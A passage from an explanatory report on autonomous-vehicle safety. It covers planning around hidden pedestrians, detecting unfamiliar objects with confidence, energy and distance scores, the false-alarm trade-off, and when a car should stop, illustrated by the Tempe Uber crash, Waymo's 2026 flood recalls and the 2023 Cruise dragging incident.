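The ordinary planner's 100% largely follows from the choice of tests. With pedestrians and cyclists, the cautious planner that simply drove more slowly had fewer collisions and made more progress than the one that planned for imagined hazards. With vehicles, planning for imagined hazards gave a better compromise, with slightly more collisions but about a third more distance. This may be because hidden vehicles mostly come from known lanes, so the planner can be less cautious elsewhere, while a pedestrian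 could be behind almost anything.

These collision rates probably make both cautious planners look safer than they are. Many of the hidden road users moved on a fixed timetable, so a slower car could miss them just by arriving late. On a real street, a car that avoids one child by arriving two seconds later might meet another. Ma and colleagues do not count a run as a success if the car avoided the hazard by arriving late or if the hazard never started moving. By that stricter measure, the slower planner succeeded in 6.1% of the pedestrian tests and the planner with imagined hazards in 9.9%.

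Another part of the study provides better evidence for slowing down. Ma and colleagues regenerated the tests around a reference car that drove 20% slower. About half of the pedestrian and cyclist encounters that previously could be avoided only with an earlier view could now be avoided after the hazard appeared.

They also measured the effect of a delay. Of 484 encounters that a car could avoid by reacting the instant the hazard appeared, 412 were still avoidable after a delay of 0.3 seconds and 378 after 0.5 seconds. A half-second delay therefore made about a fifth of them unavoidable.

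Ma and colleagues also trained a learned planner, LatentDriver, on safe manoeuvres from the simulations as well as ordinary driving logs. It collided with the hidden road user in 23.7% of the 484 avoidable encounters, compared with 78.4% after training on logs alone. But the average distance it travelled in eight seconds without the hazard fell from 71 m to 58 m, and its contacts with other road users rose from 0.4% to 4.6%.

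### Whether assuming the worst would stop traffic

The usual objection to this caution is that cities have so many hidden spaces that a car would hardly move if it had to allow for a child behind every parked vehicle. Graubohm and colleagues quantified this effect using the speed formula above, with s as the distance to the point where a pedestrian could step out from behind a parked vehicle. The limit applies only if the pedestrian could reach the car's path before the car has passed.

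As the car approaches that point, s shrinks towards zero. Graubohm and colleagues assumed a reaction time of 1 second, braking at 6.5 m/s² and a pedestrian walking at 1.6 m/s. With those figures, a car one metre short of the point may travel no faster than 0.9 m/s, which is slower than the pedestrian.

They then simulated a deliberately hard case, a narrow street with a 30 km/h limit where the car had to pass three parked recreational vehicles with a gap of only 0.325 m. Without any rule for hidden areas, the trip took 16.8 seconds. The moderate assumptions above raised this to 29.1 seconds and brought the car almost to a standstill beside each vehicle. With extreme assumptions (a very slow reaction, black ice and a pedestrian running like a sprinter), the trip took 76.0 seconds. The moderate assumptions still would not have prevented every collision, because a running child can go considerably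 faster than the assumed 1.6 m/s.

The usual reply is that a car need only prepare for what is reasonably foreseeable. *Overview of P2846* (2022), from a working group at the engineering body IEEE, asks whether a human driver would expect a pedestrian to suddenly jump sideways into the road. The resulting standard, IEEE 2846, published in April 2022, sets out a minimum set of assumptions about other road users that safety models must consider. A developer can then defend a speed by citing these shared assumptions, which critics can dispute individually.

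This reply works well for a hidden car doing 200 km/h through a town. It works less well for the child, because drivers can foresee that children may run out from behind parked vehicles. Euro NCAP, the European crash-testing programme, includes this scenario in its standard tests of emergency braking. German law lets drivers trust adults, but not children, to follow the rules, unless the adults show clear signs of impaired judgement. Yet Graubohm and colleagues observe that even prudent drivers do not usually slow to a crawl beside parked cars. Society evidently tolerates some risk here, but nobody has specified how much.

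The EU's 2022 regulation on automated vehicles requires "risk minimising behaviour" around obstructed pedestrians without describing it. If a pedestrian steps out from a hidden area, the regulation also requires the car to slow by at least 20 km/h before any collision. Graubohm and colleagues consider this physically impossible in some cases. With their reaction and braking figures, a car travelling at 30 km/h needs about 13 m to slow by that much, so it could not meet the requirement if a child stepped out 10 m ahead.

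Assumptions could at least vary with place and time. A hidden child is much more likely beside a primary school at the end of the day than on an industrial road at 3 a.m., and a car with a detailed map and a clock can distinguish the two. Developers could also publish the pedestrian speeds, reaction times and grip that they assume. Graubohm and colleagues argue that developers should not choose these assumptions alone, since one company's choice sets the speed of a whole fleet.

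Other measures can reduce the conflict between safety and traffic flow. Graubohm and colleagues cite earlier findings that extra sideways distance is the most important protection against hidden hazards. With enough distance, their speed limit has little or no effect. Sensors at the front corners see round a parked vehicle sooner than those on the roof or windscreen, and a radio warning could alert the vehicle to a hazard that no onboard sensor can detect. Where the street leaves no room to move over, the city could remove the parking spaces that create the hidden areas.

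## Detecting that something on the road is unfamiliar

Slowing down beside a parked van gives a car time to react, but the car still has to recognize a hazard when one appears. This is difficult when the object is unlike anything in the training data. Researchers have several methods for detecting unfamiliar objects, but all of them rely on sensor data, so none can reveal an unseen hazard such as a child still behind the van.

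### Why a recogniser can be confident and wrong

A typical camera recogniser sorts each object, or each pixel, into one of a fixed set of classes. Cityscapes, a set of street images that many researchers use for training, has 19 classes. The recogniser computes a raw score for each class, called a logit, and a formula called softmax turns the logits into probabilities that add up to 100%. There is normally no class for "none of these", so the recogniser divides the whole 100% among the known classes even when the camera is pointing at a sofa in the road.

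Suppose there are only three classes, and a car in the road gets logits of 4 for "car", 1 for "pedestrian" and 0 for "bicycle". The probability of "car" is

e⁴ / (e⁴ + e¹ + e⁰) ≈ 94%

A sofa in the road might get logits of 1, −2 and −3, all lower than before because the sofa does not look much like any of the three classes. But the gaps between the logits are the same, and softmax depends only on the gaps, so the network labels the sofa a car with 94% confidence.

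Ordinary training does little to prevent this because it rewards the network for telling the known classes apart and gives it no examples of anything else. In their survey *From Pixel to Mask*, Zhao, Li and Guo (2025) add that a network can produce high logits for objects it has never encountered.

### Confidence, energy and distance

The simplest test flags an object if its highest class probability is low. This would catch something that looked half like a pedestrian and half like a bicycle, but it would miss the sofa. It also causes false alarms when several classes are similar. An ordinary delivery van might get about a third each for "car", "truck" and "bus", and so look unfamiliar.

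Using the highest logit instead avoids both problems in this example, since the car's is 4 and the sofa's is 1. The *energy score* uses all the logits:

E = −T log Σ exp(z / T)

Here z is the logit for each class, the sum runs over all the classes, and T is a setting, often 1. The car's energy is about −4.1 and the sofa's about −1.1, and the higher value indicates the less familiar object. These scores need only the recogniser's outputs, so a manufacturer can add them to a supplier's software without access to its internals. They fail when an unfamiliar object gets a high logit.

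Other methods look at an earlier stage of the computation. Before it produces logits, a network converts the image into a long list of numbers, called features, that capture things like shape and texture. Engineers can run the training images through the network and record the average features μ for each class and how they vary, Σ. On the road, the software measures how far a new object's features f are from the nearest class:

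d = √((f − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (f − μ))

The *Mahalanobis distance* measures how far an object's features are from the training average, taking into account how those features vary together. With a single feature, it is the number of standard deviations from the average. It can flag an unfamiliar object even when the recogniser has labelled it confidently, but calculating it requires statistics from the training data, which a supplier may not share.

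PixOOD, one of the leading detectors, divides the image into small patches and compares each with 1,000 stored prototypes per class (de Martino, Aromolo and colleagues, 2026, *Towards Real-Time PixOOD*). It then combines the distance to the nearest prototype with the recogniser's own score, and flags the patch if that combination would be unusual for every known class. PixOOD needs no pictures of strange objects for training.

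Methods that detect unusual appearance can miss an ordinary object in the wrong place. A traffic cone in the middle of a lane is a hazard, but it looks the same as a harmless one at the roadside. In *LARAD*, Mu, Chen and Xu (2026) tried to fix this by cutting ordinary background objects out of Cityscapes images and pasting them onto the road. They trained their detector on more than 6,000 of these pictures, along with more conventional examples.

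### Disagreement between models

An ADS can also run separate perception models and compare their results. Aslam, Habib and colleagues tested this in a parking lot with a Volkswagen ID.3 (*Connected Dependability Cage*, 2026). They attached a poster of a car to a box and put the box in the vehicle's path. The camera model classified the poster as a truck, while the lidar model registered some points but did not assign them to any vehicle class. This mismatch triggered an emergency stop when the box came within a safety zone, which the software calculates from the car's speed, steering angle and braking distance. Comparing only objects inside this zone avoids alarms about distant objects that only one sensor can detect.

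Comparing two models' outputs can catch a mistake that one model makes with complete confidence, but not a mistake that both make, which is more likely if their developers trained them on similar scenes. A disagreement also doesn't show which model is right. Aslam and colleagues propose a majority vote among several models, but their test car had only two.

In another test, a separate monitor flagged a person lying on the ground as an anomaly, and the car stopped. The team then retrained the perception model on the recording. When they repeated the test, the model recognised the person, and the monitor no longer raised an alarm or triggered a stop. The monitor was working as intended, but the car still has to stop for a person in the road, so the ordinary planner must do the braking once the perception model recognises them.

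### Predicting which people a detector has missed

A detector can also miss something familiar, such as a pedestrian who is far away or partly hidden by a car. Zimmermann, Holzbach and Lerch (2026), in *Knowledge-Guided Failure Prediction*, trained a monitor to predict such misses. It compares the internal features of YOLOv8, a widely used object detector, with those of DINO, a general-purpose vision model. A poor match suggests that YOLOv8 has missed someone.

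YOLOv8 found 64.3% of the people in 2,693 everyday photos. In the photos that passed the monitor, with its false-alarm rate set at 5%, YOLOv8 found 84.5%. Three methods that score unfamiliarity raised the figure only to about 65%, so they were almost useless here. Most of the missed people probably did not look unusual, which would explain the small gain.

The gain was smaller in photos with rain, snow or fog, where the monitor raised the figure from 66.1% to 71.4%. The monitor was not tested on driving footage. Running two large vision models also takes extra time, which Zimmermann and colleagues have not yet measured.

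### Results on road-obstacle benchmarks

SegmentMeIfYouCan is a public benchmark with two tracks. *SAFe* (2026) describes one as covering larger anomalies anywhere in the scene and the other as covering small obstacles on the road. The test sets have only 100 and 327 images, and the organisers keep the correct answers private.

Researchers usually report two measures. *Average precision* summarises how many of the flagged pixels really belong to an anomaly as the detector becomes more sensitive, and 100% is perfect. The *false-positive rate at 95% recall* is the share of ordinary pixels that the detector flags when it is sensitive enough to catch 95% of the anomalous ones. These are some of the results that Mu and colleagues published in July 2026:

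| Detector | Anomalies: average precision | Anomalies: false positives | Obstacles: average precision | Obstacles: false positives |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PEBAL (2022) | 49.1% | 40.8% | 5.0% | 12.7% |
| UNO | 96.3% | 2.0% | 93.2% | 0.2% |
| MultiShiftSeg | 91.9% | 4.9% | 95.3% | 0.07% |
| OoDDINO | 85.6% | 7.7% | 94.5% | 0.05% |
| PixOOD | 68.9% | 54.3% | 88.9% | 0.3% |
| LARAD | 96.6% | 2.5% | 90.6% | 0.07% |

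Detectors have improved rapidly since 2022, but none leads on every measure. PixOOD, for example, does poorly on the anomaly track but ranks first on LostAndFound, an older dataset of street scenes with 37 kinds of small obstacles.

Some LostAndFound obstacles, such as bicycles, belong to classes that recognisers are already trained to identify. LostAndFound-NoKnown excludes them. The Fishyscapes benchmark applies a similar filter to LostAndFound images. On that benchmark, PixOOD has an average precision of 93.6%, compared with 77.8% for LARAD. Mu and colleagues, who developed LARAD, attribute its lower score to its reliance on the layout of the scene, which makes it less sensitive to very small, isolated objects. A developer who wants to detect both misplaced cones and small debris might therefore need two detectors.

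High scores on LostAndFound also depend on the standard test counting only pixels on the road. De Martino and colleagues got an average precision of 87.5% this way with a smaller version of PixOOD, but 0.2% when they counted the whole image. The detector then had to flag 70% of the other pixels to catch 95% of the obstacle pixels, because it classed so much beside the road as unfamiliar.

If a car discarded alarms from outside the road, the standard test would be fair. But the car would first have to identify the road correctly, and it would lose any warning about a strange animal on the verge.

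Even a low false-positive rate can produce mostly false alarms when anomalies are rare. *ReinSeg* (2026) uses a lidar test set in which only 87,499 of about 194 million points belong to an anomaly. If a detector caught 95% of the anomalous points and wrongly flagged 1% of the others, it would produce about 23 false points for every true one. Software can group neighbouring points and discard stray ones, but that makes it more likely to miss a small object.

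Processing time is less of a problem than it used to be. De Martino and colleagues cut PixOOD's processing time on an Nvidia computer designed for vehicles and robots from 240 to 13 milliseconds per image, excluding image loading. They used images 640 pixels wide, whereas the accuracy test on LostAndFound used images 2,048 pixels wide. An obstacle 20 pixels across in the larger image would be only about 6 across in the smaller one, less than half the width of a patch. The fast version may therefore miss objects that PixOOD would find in the larger images.

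### Vision-language models and the COOOL videos

The benchmarks above use still images, but hazards on the road develop over time. *COOOL*, short for "Challenge Of Out-Of-Label" (AlShami, Kalita and colleagues, 2024), consists of over 200 dashcam videos. The hazards include kangaroos, wild boars, plastic bags and smoke, as well as cars and pedestrians. More than 10,000 of the labels mark objects smaller than 50 by 50 pixels. A system has to identify when the driver starts to react, which object is the hazard and what it is.

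An ordinary object detector found 72.6% of the rare hazards in these videos, according to *Unseen Hazard Recognition in Autonomous Driving Using Vision–Language and Sensor-Based Temporal Models* (2026). Adding a model that processed 16 frames at a time made the results steadier, but the system then found slightly fewer of the hazards (71.8%). It scored 0.65 at distinguishing hazardous from normal driving, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. It ran at 10 to 12 frames a second on a powerful desktop graphics card.

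Greer, Keskar and colleagues (2026), in *Vision and Language*, used CLIP, a model that measures how well an image matches a piece of text. Their system compares how well each frame matches a phrase about a hazard with how well it matches one about a normal scene. It does not need to locate the hazard or have a class for it. They tested it on the COOOL videos and a similar amount of uneventful driving.

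When a match with any of seven categories, such as "animal" or "road debris", could trigger an alert, the system flagged 96% of the hazard clips but also 66% of the normal ones. When an alert required a match with both a general hazard prompt and one of the categories, it flagged 92% of the hazard clips and 30% of the normal ones. Requiring both matches clearly helps, but both sets of figures are generous because an alert at any point in a hazard clip counted as a success, even if it came too late, and the researchers had tuned the thresholds on the same hazard videos.

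The system was much better at detecting fog or smoke than debris, perhaps because CLIP shrinks the image and loses small objects. Its performance also depended heavily on wording. For roadworks, replacing one pair of phrases with another that meant much the same thing cut the overall score by almost half.

Larger vision-language models can reason about a scene instead of just matching it to phrases, but they are slower. In *A Semantic Observer Layer for Autonomous Vehicles*, Runwal, Gajare and colleagues (2026) tested Nvidia's Cosmos-Reason1-7B as a monitor that would run alongside the main driving software. They gave it five frames at a time from practice clips for the British hazard-perception test and limited its answer to a word such as "Anomaly" or "Normal". Without optimisation, the model took about 25 seconds per frame. The best version for video took 0.485 seconds per check on a high-end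 desktop graphics card.

That version caught 51 of 66 hazards (77%), but it also flagged 84 of 180 normal cases, so only 38% of its alarms were correct. Runwal and colleagues had set targets of at least 90% for hazards caught and 80% for correct alarms. A more heavily compressed version was about 0.05 seconds faster but missed 59 of the 66 hazards, although the same compression had worked reasonably well on still images. Developers therefore need to repeat their accuracy tests after speeding up a model.

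A car travelling at 54 km/h covers about 7 m in 0.485 seconds. In this experiment, a new check began only every two seconds, which added further delay. A monitor like this could help with a burning car visible from far away, but it would be too slow for a child running into the road.

The question also affects what such a model reports. Shin (2026), in *The inattentional gap in task conditioned AI models*, gave several models written radiology cases and asked for a detailed assessment of a lung nodule. GPT-4o, a model from 2024, mentioned a second, life-threatening finding in only 8% of cases, compared with nearly all of them when told to report everything significant. The effect was weaker in driving scenarios, where the hazards were more obvious, but it still seems unwise to ask a model only whether the lane is clear. Even a model that recognises a hazard in general terms may not reason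 reliably about the details, as *BD-HazardVLM* (2026) found in tests of three open models on road scenes from Bangladesh.

### False alarms and the delay needed to reduce them

A false-alarm rate of 1% per frame is too high for a detector that triggers braking. At 10 frames a second, the detector processes 600 frames a minute and raises about six false alarms. Passengers would not want to ride in a car that braked needlessly every ten seconds.

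The usual remedy is to combine results over time, for example by having the car respond only after three alarms in a row. If errors in successive frames were independent, the chance of three together would be 0.01³, or one in a million, and the car would respond falsely about once every 28 hours. The third frame arrives 0.2 seconds after the first, so at 54 km/h the car travels another 3 m before it responds.

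Errors in successive frames are correlated, though. A reflection that triggers a false alarm in one frame will probably trigger another in the next. If each false alarm had an 80% chance of continuing into the following frame, the six false frames a minute would form a little over one cluster a minute, and about two-thirds of the clusters would last three frames or more. The car would then respond wrongly about three times every four minutes. A longer wait would remove more of these errors, but a reflection can last several seconds. Evidence from another sensor would be more useful than more frames from the same camera.

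Waiting for repeated alarms can also cause the detector to miss real hazards. If it catches a real object in 90% of frames, again with independent errors, it has only a 73% chance of catching it in all of the first three. Requiring three alarms in any five frames raises the chance to 99%, but the decision can take 0.4 seconds. In simulations by Ma and colleagues, a half-second delay made about a fifth of avoidable collisions unavoidable.

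Runwal and colleagues also propose requiring several alarms in a row. If the model takes almost half a second per check, waiting for three alarms instead of one would add about a second, in which a vehicle at 54 km/h travels about 15 m.

The balance is harder to strike because strange events are rare. In the earlier illustration, a car met one every 10,000 miles, or about every 500 hours of driving at 20 mph. Even at the optimistic rate of one false response every 28 hours, the car would respond falsely about 18 times for each real event. That may be tolerable if the car only eases off the accelerator, but not if it stops in a traffic lane.

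### The Tempe crash

On the night of March 18, 2018, Elaine Herzberg was walking her bicycle across a wide road in Tempe, Arizona, away from any crosswalk, when an Uber test vehicle hit and killed her. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) found that the vehicle's radar had detected her 5.6 seconds before the impact, when it was travelling at about 44 mph (71 km/h). With a reaction time of half a second and firm braking at 7 m/s², a car needs about 37 m to stop from that speed, so the Uber vehicle could have started to respond as late as two seconds before the impact and still stopped in time.

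The software labelled her a vehicle, then "other", switched between the two several times, and later labelled her a bicycle. Each time the label changed, it stopped using her previous positions to predict her path, although they would have shown that she was moving steadily across the road towards the car's path. It treated anything labelled "other" as stationary, and it generally predicted that vehicles and bicycles would continue along their lane. Its designers had also made no allowance for pedestrians crossing outside a crosswalk.

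Uber's software determined 1.2 seconds before impact that a collision was imminent. Because Uber was worried about false alarms, it had programmed a one-second pause before emergency braking so that the system could verify the hazard or the human operator could take over. The operator had been looking at her phone. When the pause ended, 0.2 seconds remained before impact.

The NTSB gave the operator's failure to watch the road as the probable cause and criticised Uber's safety culture. The crash also shows that software should store an object's track separately from its label. The sensors provide an object's position and speed even when the recogniser cannot identify it, and the software can keep that history when the label changes. Uber's pause was a crude way of combining alarms over time, and it began so late because the software had already discarded several seconds of evidence.

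### Avoiding an object without naming it

A car can avoid an object without identifying it. Aslam and colleagues describe a backup system that groups neighboring lidar points into clusters and fits simple shapes to them, such as rectangles and cylinders. It uses fixed geometric rules and needs no training data, so a sofa is no harder for it to detect than a car of the same size. They have not yet tested the switch from the main system to this backup. Its size rules also need care, because a rule that only accepts shapes like cars and standing pedestrians could discard a person lying down.

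A car that relies on geometry can mistake harmless things for solid obstacles. A plastic bag drifting across a highway can produce a cluster of lidar points like any other object, so the car may brake hard unnecessarily. Steam from a manhole can also reflect laser pulses and look like a wall. Radar passes through steam, so a lidar cluster with no radar return may be harmless. But a foam mattress may also reflect little radar energy, so a car that relied on this test alone could drive into one.

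A fire hose causes the opposite problem. It is only a few centimetres high, so software that treats low objects as part of the road surface will drive over it. More sensitive software would detect the hose, but it would also react to fallen leaves, speed bumps and uneven asphalt. Driving over the hose might not damage the car, but it endangers the firefighters who depend on the water. Software can determine that the car should stop only if it recognises the hose or the fire scene around it.

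A reasonable default is to avoid every object unless there is good evidence that the car can safely drive over or through it. The car then will not ignore a solid object just because it is unsure what the object is, although it still might if it confidently misidentifies the object. The rule makes the car brake more often for bags and steam, and it does not help with hazards that are not objects, such as deep water.

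Identifying an object also helps to predict its movement. Position and speed are enough to avoid a sofa, but they don't distinguish a dog standing at the kerb, which may run into the road, from a litter bin.

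## Choosing a response when the hazard is uncertain

A car often has to act before it can determine whether there is danger ahead. Water across a road may be a shallow puddle or a metre deep, and the sensors measure only its surface. The car can continue, slow down, stop in its lane, go round, turn back, pull over or ask remote staff for help. Its designers have to consider both how likely the danger is and how bad each mistake would be.

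### When a small chance of danger justifies stopping

In the simplest case, the car either drives on or stops. Let p be the probability that the way ahead is dangerous, C(stop) the cost of a needless stop and C(enter) the cost of driving into the danger. Driving on has an expected cost of p × C(enter), so the car should stop when

p > C(stop) / C(enter)

Suppose driving into the hazard does 1,000 units of harm. On a quiet street, a needless stop might do 1 unit of harm, mostly in lost time, so the car should stop whenever p, the probability that the hazard is real, is above 0.1%. On a fast road, a driver behind might run into the stopped car. If a needless stop there does 50 units of harm, the threshold rises to 5%. These values are illustrative, but they show why the same suspicious patch of road might justify a stop in one place and not in another.

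The formula includes C(stop) even when the danger turns out to be real. If it included C(stop) only when the stop was needless, the threshold would be C(stop) / (C(stop) + C(enter)), or 4.8% instead of 5% on the fast road. The difference hardly matters as long as C(enter) is much larger than C(stop).

The rule also applies to alarms from an imperfect detector. In the earlier illustration, a car had about 18 false alarms for every real hazard, so p was about 5% after a single alarm. That is about 50 times the threshold for the quiet street but barely reaches the threshold for the fast road. Stopping for every alarm might therefore be sensible at low speed, but on a highway the car would usually do better to slow down and collect more evidence.

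The hard part is estimating p, the probability that a scene is dangerous. To be 95% confident that a kind of scene is dangerous less than once in 1,000 times, an engineer needs about 3,000 examples of it, none of them dangerous. Nobody has that many examples of most unusual hazards, and recognition software tends to be overconfident about them. A designer may do better with a simple rule, such as never entering water of unknown depth, than with a formula that needs a precise probability.

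The harm a response might cause is uncertain too, and some of it falls on people outside the car. A needless stop may delay a passenger by five minutes, but it may do much more harm if a fire crew is stuck behind the car. But designers can also give too much weight to not blocking others, as Waymo in effect did when its cars moved off from stopped school buses to avoid blocking them.

Stopping also does more harm when many cars do it at once. A single robotaxi that stops at a flooded intersection is a nuisance, but in a storm dozens can stop within an hour and block the routes that ambulances need. A company that sets C(stop) based on one car on an ordinary day will set it too low for a storm.

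### The San Antonio flood

On April 20, 2026, an unoccupied Waymo car came to a flooded section of a 40 mph (64 km/h) road in San Antonio. In recall filing 26E026 with NHTSA, Waymo wrote that the car "detected potentially untraversable flood water and proceeded at reduced speed". The flood swept it into Salado Creek, according to AccuWeather's *Waymo suspends robotaxi service in 6 cities after floodwater incidents* (2026). Recovering the car took most of a day.

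FOX Weather's *Waymo recalls more than 3,500 self-driving cars* reports that two flash flood warnings, both tagged as a "considerable" threat, were in effect around the city that day. Given those warnings and the car's own detection of the water, the chance that the road was impassable was probably far above 5%. The car should have stopped even under the higher of the two illustrative thresholds.

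Waymo said the defect could cause its cars on higher-speed roads to "slow but not stop" for a lane the car had identified as possibly impassable. The recall covered 3,791 vehicles, and Waymo estimated that all of them had the defect. It left the field for the cause blank. The software may have penalized stopping more heavily on faster roads, which would explain why the defect was limited to them, but the car may also have had too little time to judge the water at that speed.

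The car in San Antonio was empty, but the defect could also affect cars carrying passengers. Government Technology notes that Waymo cars with passengers aboard had already got stuck in floodwater in Phoenix, including during a storm the previous September. No one was hurt, and tow trucks pulled the cars out.

### Why slowing down was a poor compromise

For many hazards, slowing down is a sensible middle course between stopping and driving on, because a slower car does less damage if it hits something. Impact energy is proportional to the square of the speed, so halving the speed cuts the energy to a quarter. But if the danger comes from entering the hazard at all, slowing down may remove almost none of it. For example, a car that drives into a deep, fast current at 15 mph still floats away.

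The table compares the expected losses when p is 10%, using the fast-road figures above. It is based on the assumptions that slowing to half speed causes a loss of 5 units and that the harm from hitting debris is proportional to the energy of the impact.

| Response | Debris the car might hit | Water that might be too deep |
|---|---|---|
| Continue at full speed | 100 | 100 |
| Slow to half speed and continue | 30 | 105 |
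| Stop | 50 | 50 |

Slowing down is the best of the three choices for the debris but the worst for the water, where the car loses time and then runs the same risk. A fallen power line or a collapsed bridge would give much the same result as the water. In a construction zone, a lower speed does protect workers who might step out, and Waymo included it in the remedy it filed with NHTSA for its work-zone recall, 26E035.

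A car that crosses shallow water fast can lose contact with the road, and slowing down prevents that. A designer thinking mainly of puddles could reasonably have made the car slow down for water. It is a mistake to use the same response when the system detects that the water may be impassable.

Slowing down can still be the right first response if the car uses the extra time to reconsider. At 40 mph, with a reaction time of half a second and braking at 4 m/s² on a wet road, a car needs about 49 m to stop. At 15 mph it needs about 9 m. A car that slows early can therefore wait to decide until it is much closer to the water, where it can better see the kerbs, the current and any stranded vehicles. But it needs a rule for what to do if it is still unsure 9 m from the water, and in this case the rule should have been to stop.

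### The recall and the later pauses

On the day of the flood, Waymo limited its service, using weather-related controls and changes to the cars' maps to exclude times and places with an elevated risk of flooding on faster roads. Its safety board decided on a recall on April 24. The recall filing describes these limits as an interim remedy and mentions no change to what a car would do once it reached the water. In its May 11 letter, *ADS Software May Allow Vehicle to Drive onto a Flooded Roadway* (2026), NHTSA told Waymo to file an amended report describing the final remedy.

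The limits failed in Atlanta on May 20, nine days after that letter, when heavy rain and clogged drains flooded streets and an unoccupied Waymo car got stuck in standing water. The National Weather Service had not yet issued any flood warning, watch or advisory, and none of Waymo's internal triggers had taken effect, according to FOX 5 Atlanta's *Waymo suspends Atlanta service after sudden downpour traps driverless car*.

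Weather limits might have kept the San Antonio car off the road, since warnings were already in effect. In Atlanta, the triggers lagged behind the storm, so the limits could not help at first. Weather limits would also not help with a burst water main on a dry day. Waymo did not answer a reporter who asked how a car would respond to that, according to the Atlanta Journal-Constitution's *Waymo Atlanta operations paused after robotaxis got stuck in flash floods* (2026).

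Waymo then paused service in Atlanta, Nashville and four Texas cities, including San Antonio, where it had already suspended rides for weeks after the April flood. It resumed service in San Antonio in September. By then, it had sped up its response to changing weather and updated its software to detect floodwater better and adjust routes, according to CultureMap San Antonio's *Waymo reboots San Antonio robotaxis after April flooding incident* (2026). A spokesperson told KSAT that the company had also audited flood-prone areas (*Are driverless cars ‘Waymo’ or way less expensive?*, 2026).

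By October, Waymo said it had fixed the flooding issues, according to Texas Public Radio's *Waymo and Tesla brought driverless cars to San Antonio in 2026* (2026). It is unclear whether these updates are the final remedy the recall requires.

The updated cars were on the road when a storm hit San Francisco on November 18. The mayor said at least five Waymo cars came to a standstill on flooded streets (Infobae, *Una tormenta histórica inundó San Francisco y dejó robotaxis de Waymo varados*, 2026). Waymo had watched the storm for hours and reduced the number of cars on the road, but it did not suspend service until after 11 a.m.

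When forecasters expected more storms the following week, Waymo stopped service at 4 a.m. on Monday, November 23, before the worst of the weather. "Operating responsibly means knowing when to stay off the roads," the company wrote, as quoted in the Los Angeles Times' *Waymo pauses service ahead of San Francisco storms* (2026). Pausing a whole fleet works only for hazards that someone can forecast, and it cancels trips even though most would have gone well. But it prevents many cars from getting stuck at once, and no car has to judge the depth of water.

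### Stopping in the lane

Stopping is usually the best response when the danger lies ahead and staying still keeps the car out of it. It also keeps other choices open, because a car that stops before reaching floodwater can still turn back. Stopping causes problems when there is no danger, when traffic behind can't stop or get past, or when the car stops somewhere dangerous, such as on a level crossing or in the middle of a flood.

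In early May, a few weeks after the San Antonio flood, a Waymo car in Austin blocked traffic on North Lamar, apparently because of water over the road. According to FOX 7 Austin's *Waymo software recall issued after vehicle swept away by Texas floodwaters*, witnesses said that human drivers in the next lane got through without trouble. If the water was equally shallow in both lanes, the stop was needless, but it was still a much less harmful mistake than driving into deep water. If a car being swept away is 1,000 times as harmful as a needless stop, a company should accept hundreds of stops like this one to prevent a single car from being swept away.

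In the November storm, one San Francisco car stopped in the lane with the least water, blocking the part of the street that other drivers could have used. Engadget's *Waymo pauses service in San Francisco after robotaxis get stuck* (2026) describes another that stood in a flooded crosswalk while drivers steered around it. These cars may have been right not to go further, but they would have caused less trouble by stopping earlier, where other vehicles could pass or turn.

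Stopping can do far more harm when a fault affects a whole fleet. In April 2026, at least a hundred robotaxis run by the Chinese company Baidu stopped abruptly in traffic in one city, according to Semafor's *Waymo suspends services in six US cities after flooding* (2026). Stopping would often count as a safe outcome for a single vehicle, but on a fast road a stopped car is an unexpected hazard for everyone behind it.

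### Going round and turning back

Driving around a hazard works well when the hazard has clear edges, such as a sofa in one lane of an empty two-lane street. The car must see that the other lane is free and have room to return to its own. Driving around can go wrong if the hazard extends further than the car has detected, as a fallen power line might, or if the obstacle is there to stop traffic.

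In November, California Highway Patrol cars were holding back traffic on Interstate 280 in San Francisco when a Waymo car tried to pass them. California's Department of Motor Vehicles cited this incident when it barred Waymo from the state's freeways, according to CBS News' *California DMV blocks Waymo robotaxis from freeways after construction zone incidents*. A planner that treats a slow vehicle only as an obstacle will look for a gap beside it, and here the gap led to whatever the officers were keeping traffic away from.

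During the Atlanta flood, Rachael Knudsen, a videographer for the Atlanta Journal-Constitution, was riding in a Waymo car that reached standing water under a bridge. Cars in the left lane were getting through fairly easily, but the Waymo took the right lane, where the water was deeper, and got stuck. The other cars' crossings were useful evidence that the left lane was passable, though such evidence is weaker for a car that sits lower than the ones ahead.

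Turning back suits a hazard that fills the whole road. It needs space and a gap in traffic, so it's often impossible on a divided highway or when cars are queued behind. It also assumes the way back is better. Knudsen's car had already got stuck twice before it reached the bridge. The second time, about 15 minutes after the first, it drove into a flooded street at normal speed and sat there for five to ten minutes before getting out on its own.

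One flooded spot makes it more likely that nearby streets have flooded too. After the first incident, the car should have raised its estimate of p for the whole neighbourhood, slowed down well before reaching any more water and perhaps ended the trip. It drove into the flooded street at normal speed, which suggests that it treated each stretch of water as unrelated to the others. Knudsen's journey, normally 20 minutes, took two and a half hours.

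### Pulling over and asking for help

Pulling over gets a car out of traffic and is a common way to reach a minimal risk condition. It is a good response to a failing sensor on a road with a wide shoulder. But the car has to cross more ground to pull over, and that ground may be more dangerous than its lane. Knudsen's car first got stuck because it tried to pull over into a flooded church parking lot. She said that a customer service agent had to reverse it out.

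Asking for help makes sense when a person looking at the car's camera images could answer a question that the software can't, such as whether a barrier is closed. It cannot replace the other responses, because the car has to do something while it waits. It is too slow for a child running into the road, and it works badly when many cars ask at once. Requests piled up this way during the San Francisco power outage of December 2025, which Waymo discusses in *autonomously navigating the real world* (2025). Infobae reported that in the November storm, a passenger's car stopped in a flooded intersection, and staff tried for half an hour before they got it into the right-hand lane.

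### The Cruise collision of October 2023

The worst known failure of a standard safe stop happened in San Francisco on the night of October 2, 2023. A human driver hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a driverless car operated by Cruise, a General Motors subsidiary. The Cruise car braked hard but hit her and stopped with her underneath. It then tried to pull over, dragging her about 20 feet (6 m) at up to roughly 7 mph before it stopped again. She survived with serious injuries.

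Engineers from the consulting firm Exponent later reviewed the crash for Cruise and found that the software had wrongly classified it as a side impact. The car therefore moved out of the traffic lane, as Cruise had designed it to do after that kind of collision. This is often the right response to a minor side impact with another car, but the actual crash was very different.

A standard safe stop depends on the car identifying its situation correctly. Pulling over is safe if the roadside is clear and nobody is under the car or in front of it. After the first impact, the Cruise car had strong evidence that it had hit something but no reliable information about where the pedestrian was. Even a small chance that she was underneath should have kept it still, because blocking a city street for a few minutes would have done far less harm than driving with her under the car.

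Cruise recalled 950 vehicles the following month and changed the software so that cars would stay where they were after more kinds of collision. This fixes that error, but staying put can also be wrong, for example if the car is on fire beside other vehicles or has stopped on a railway line. Deciding where to stop, like deciding whether to stop, requires weighing how likely each possible outcome is and how bad it would be.

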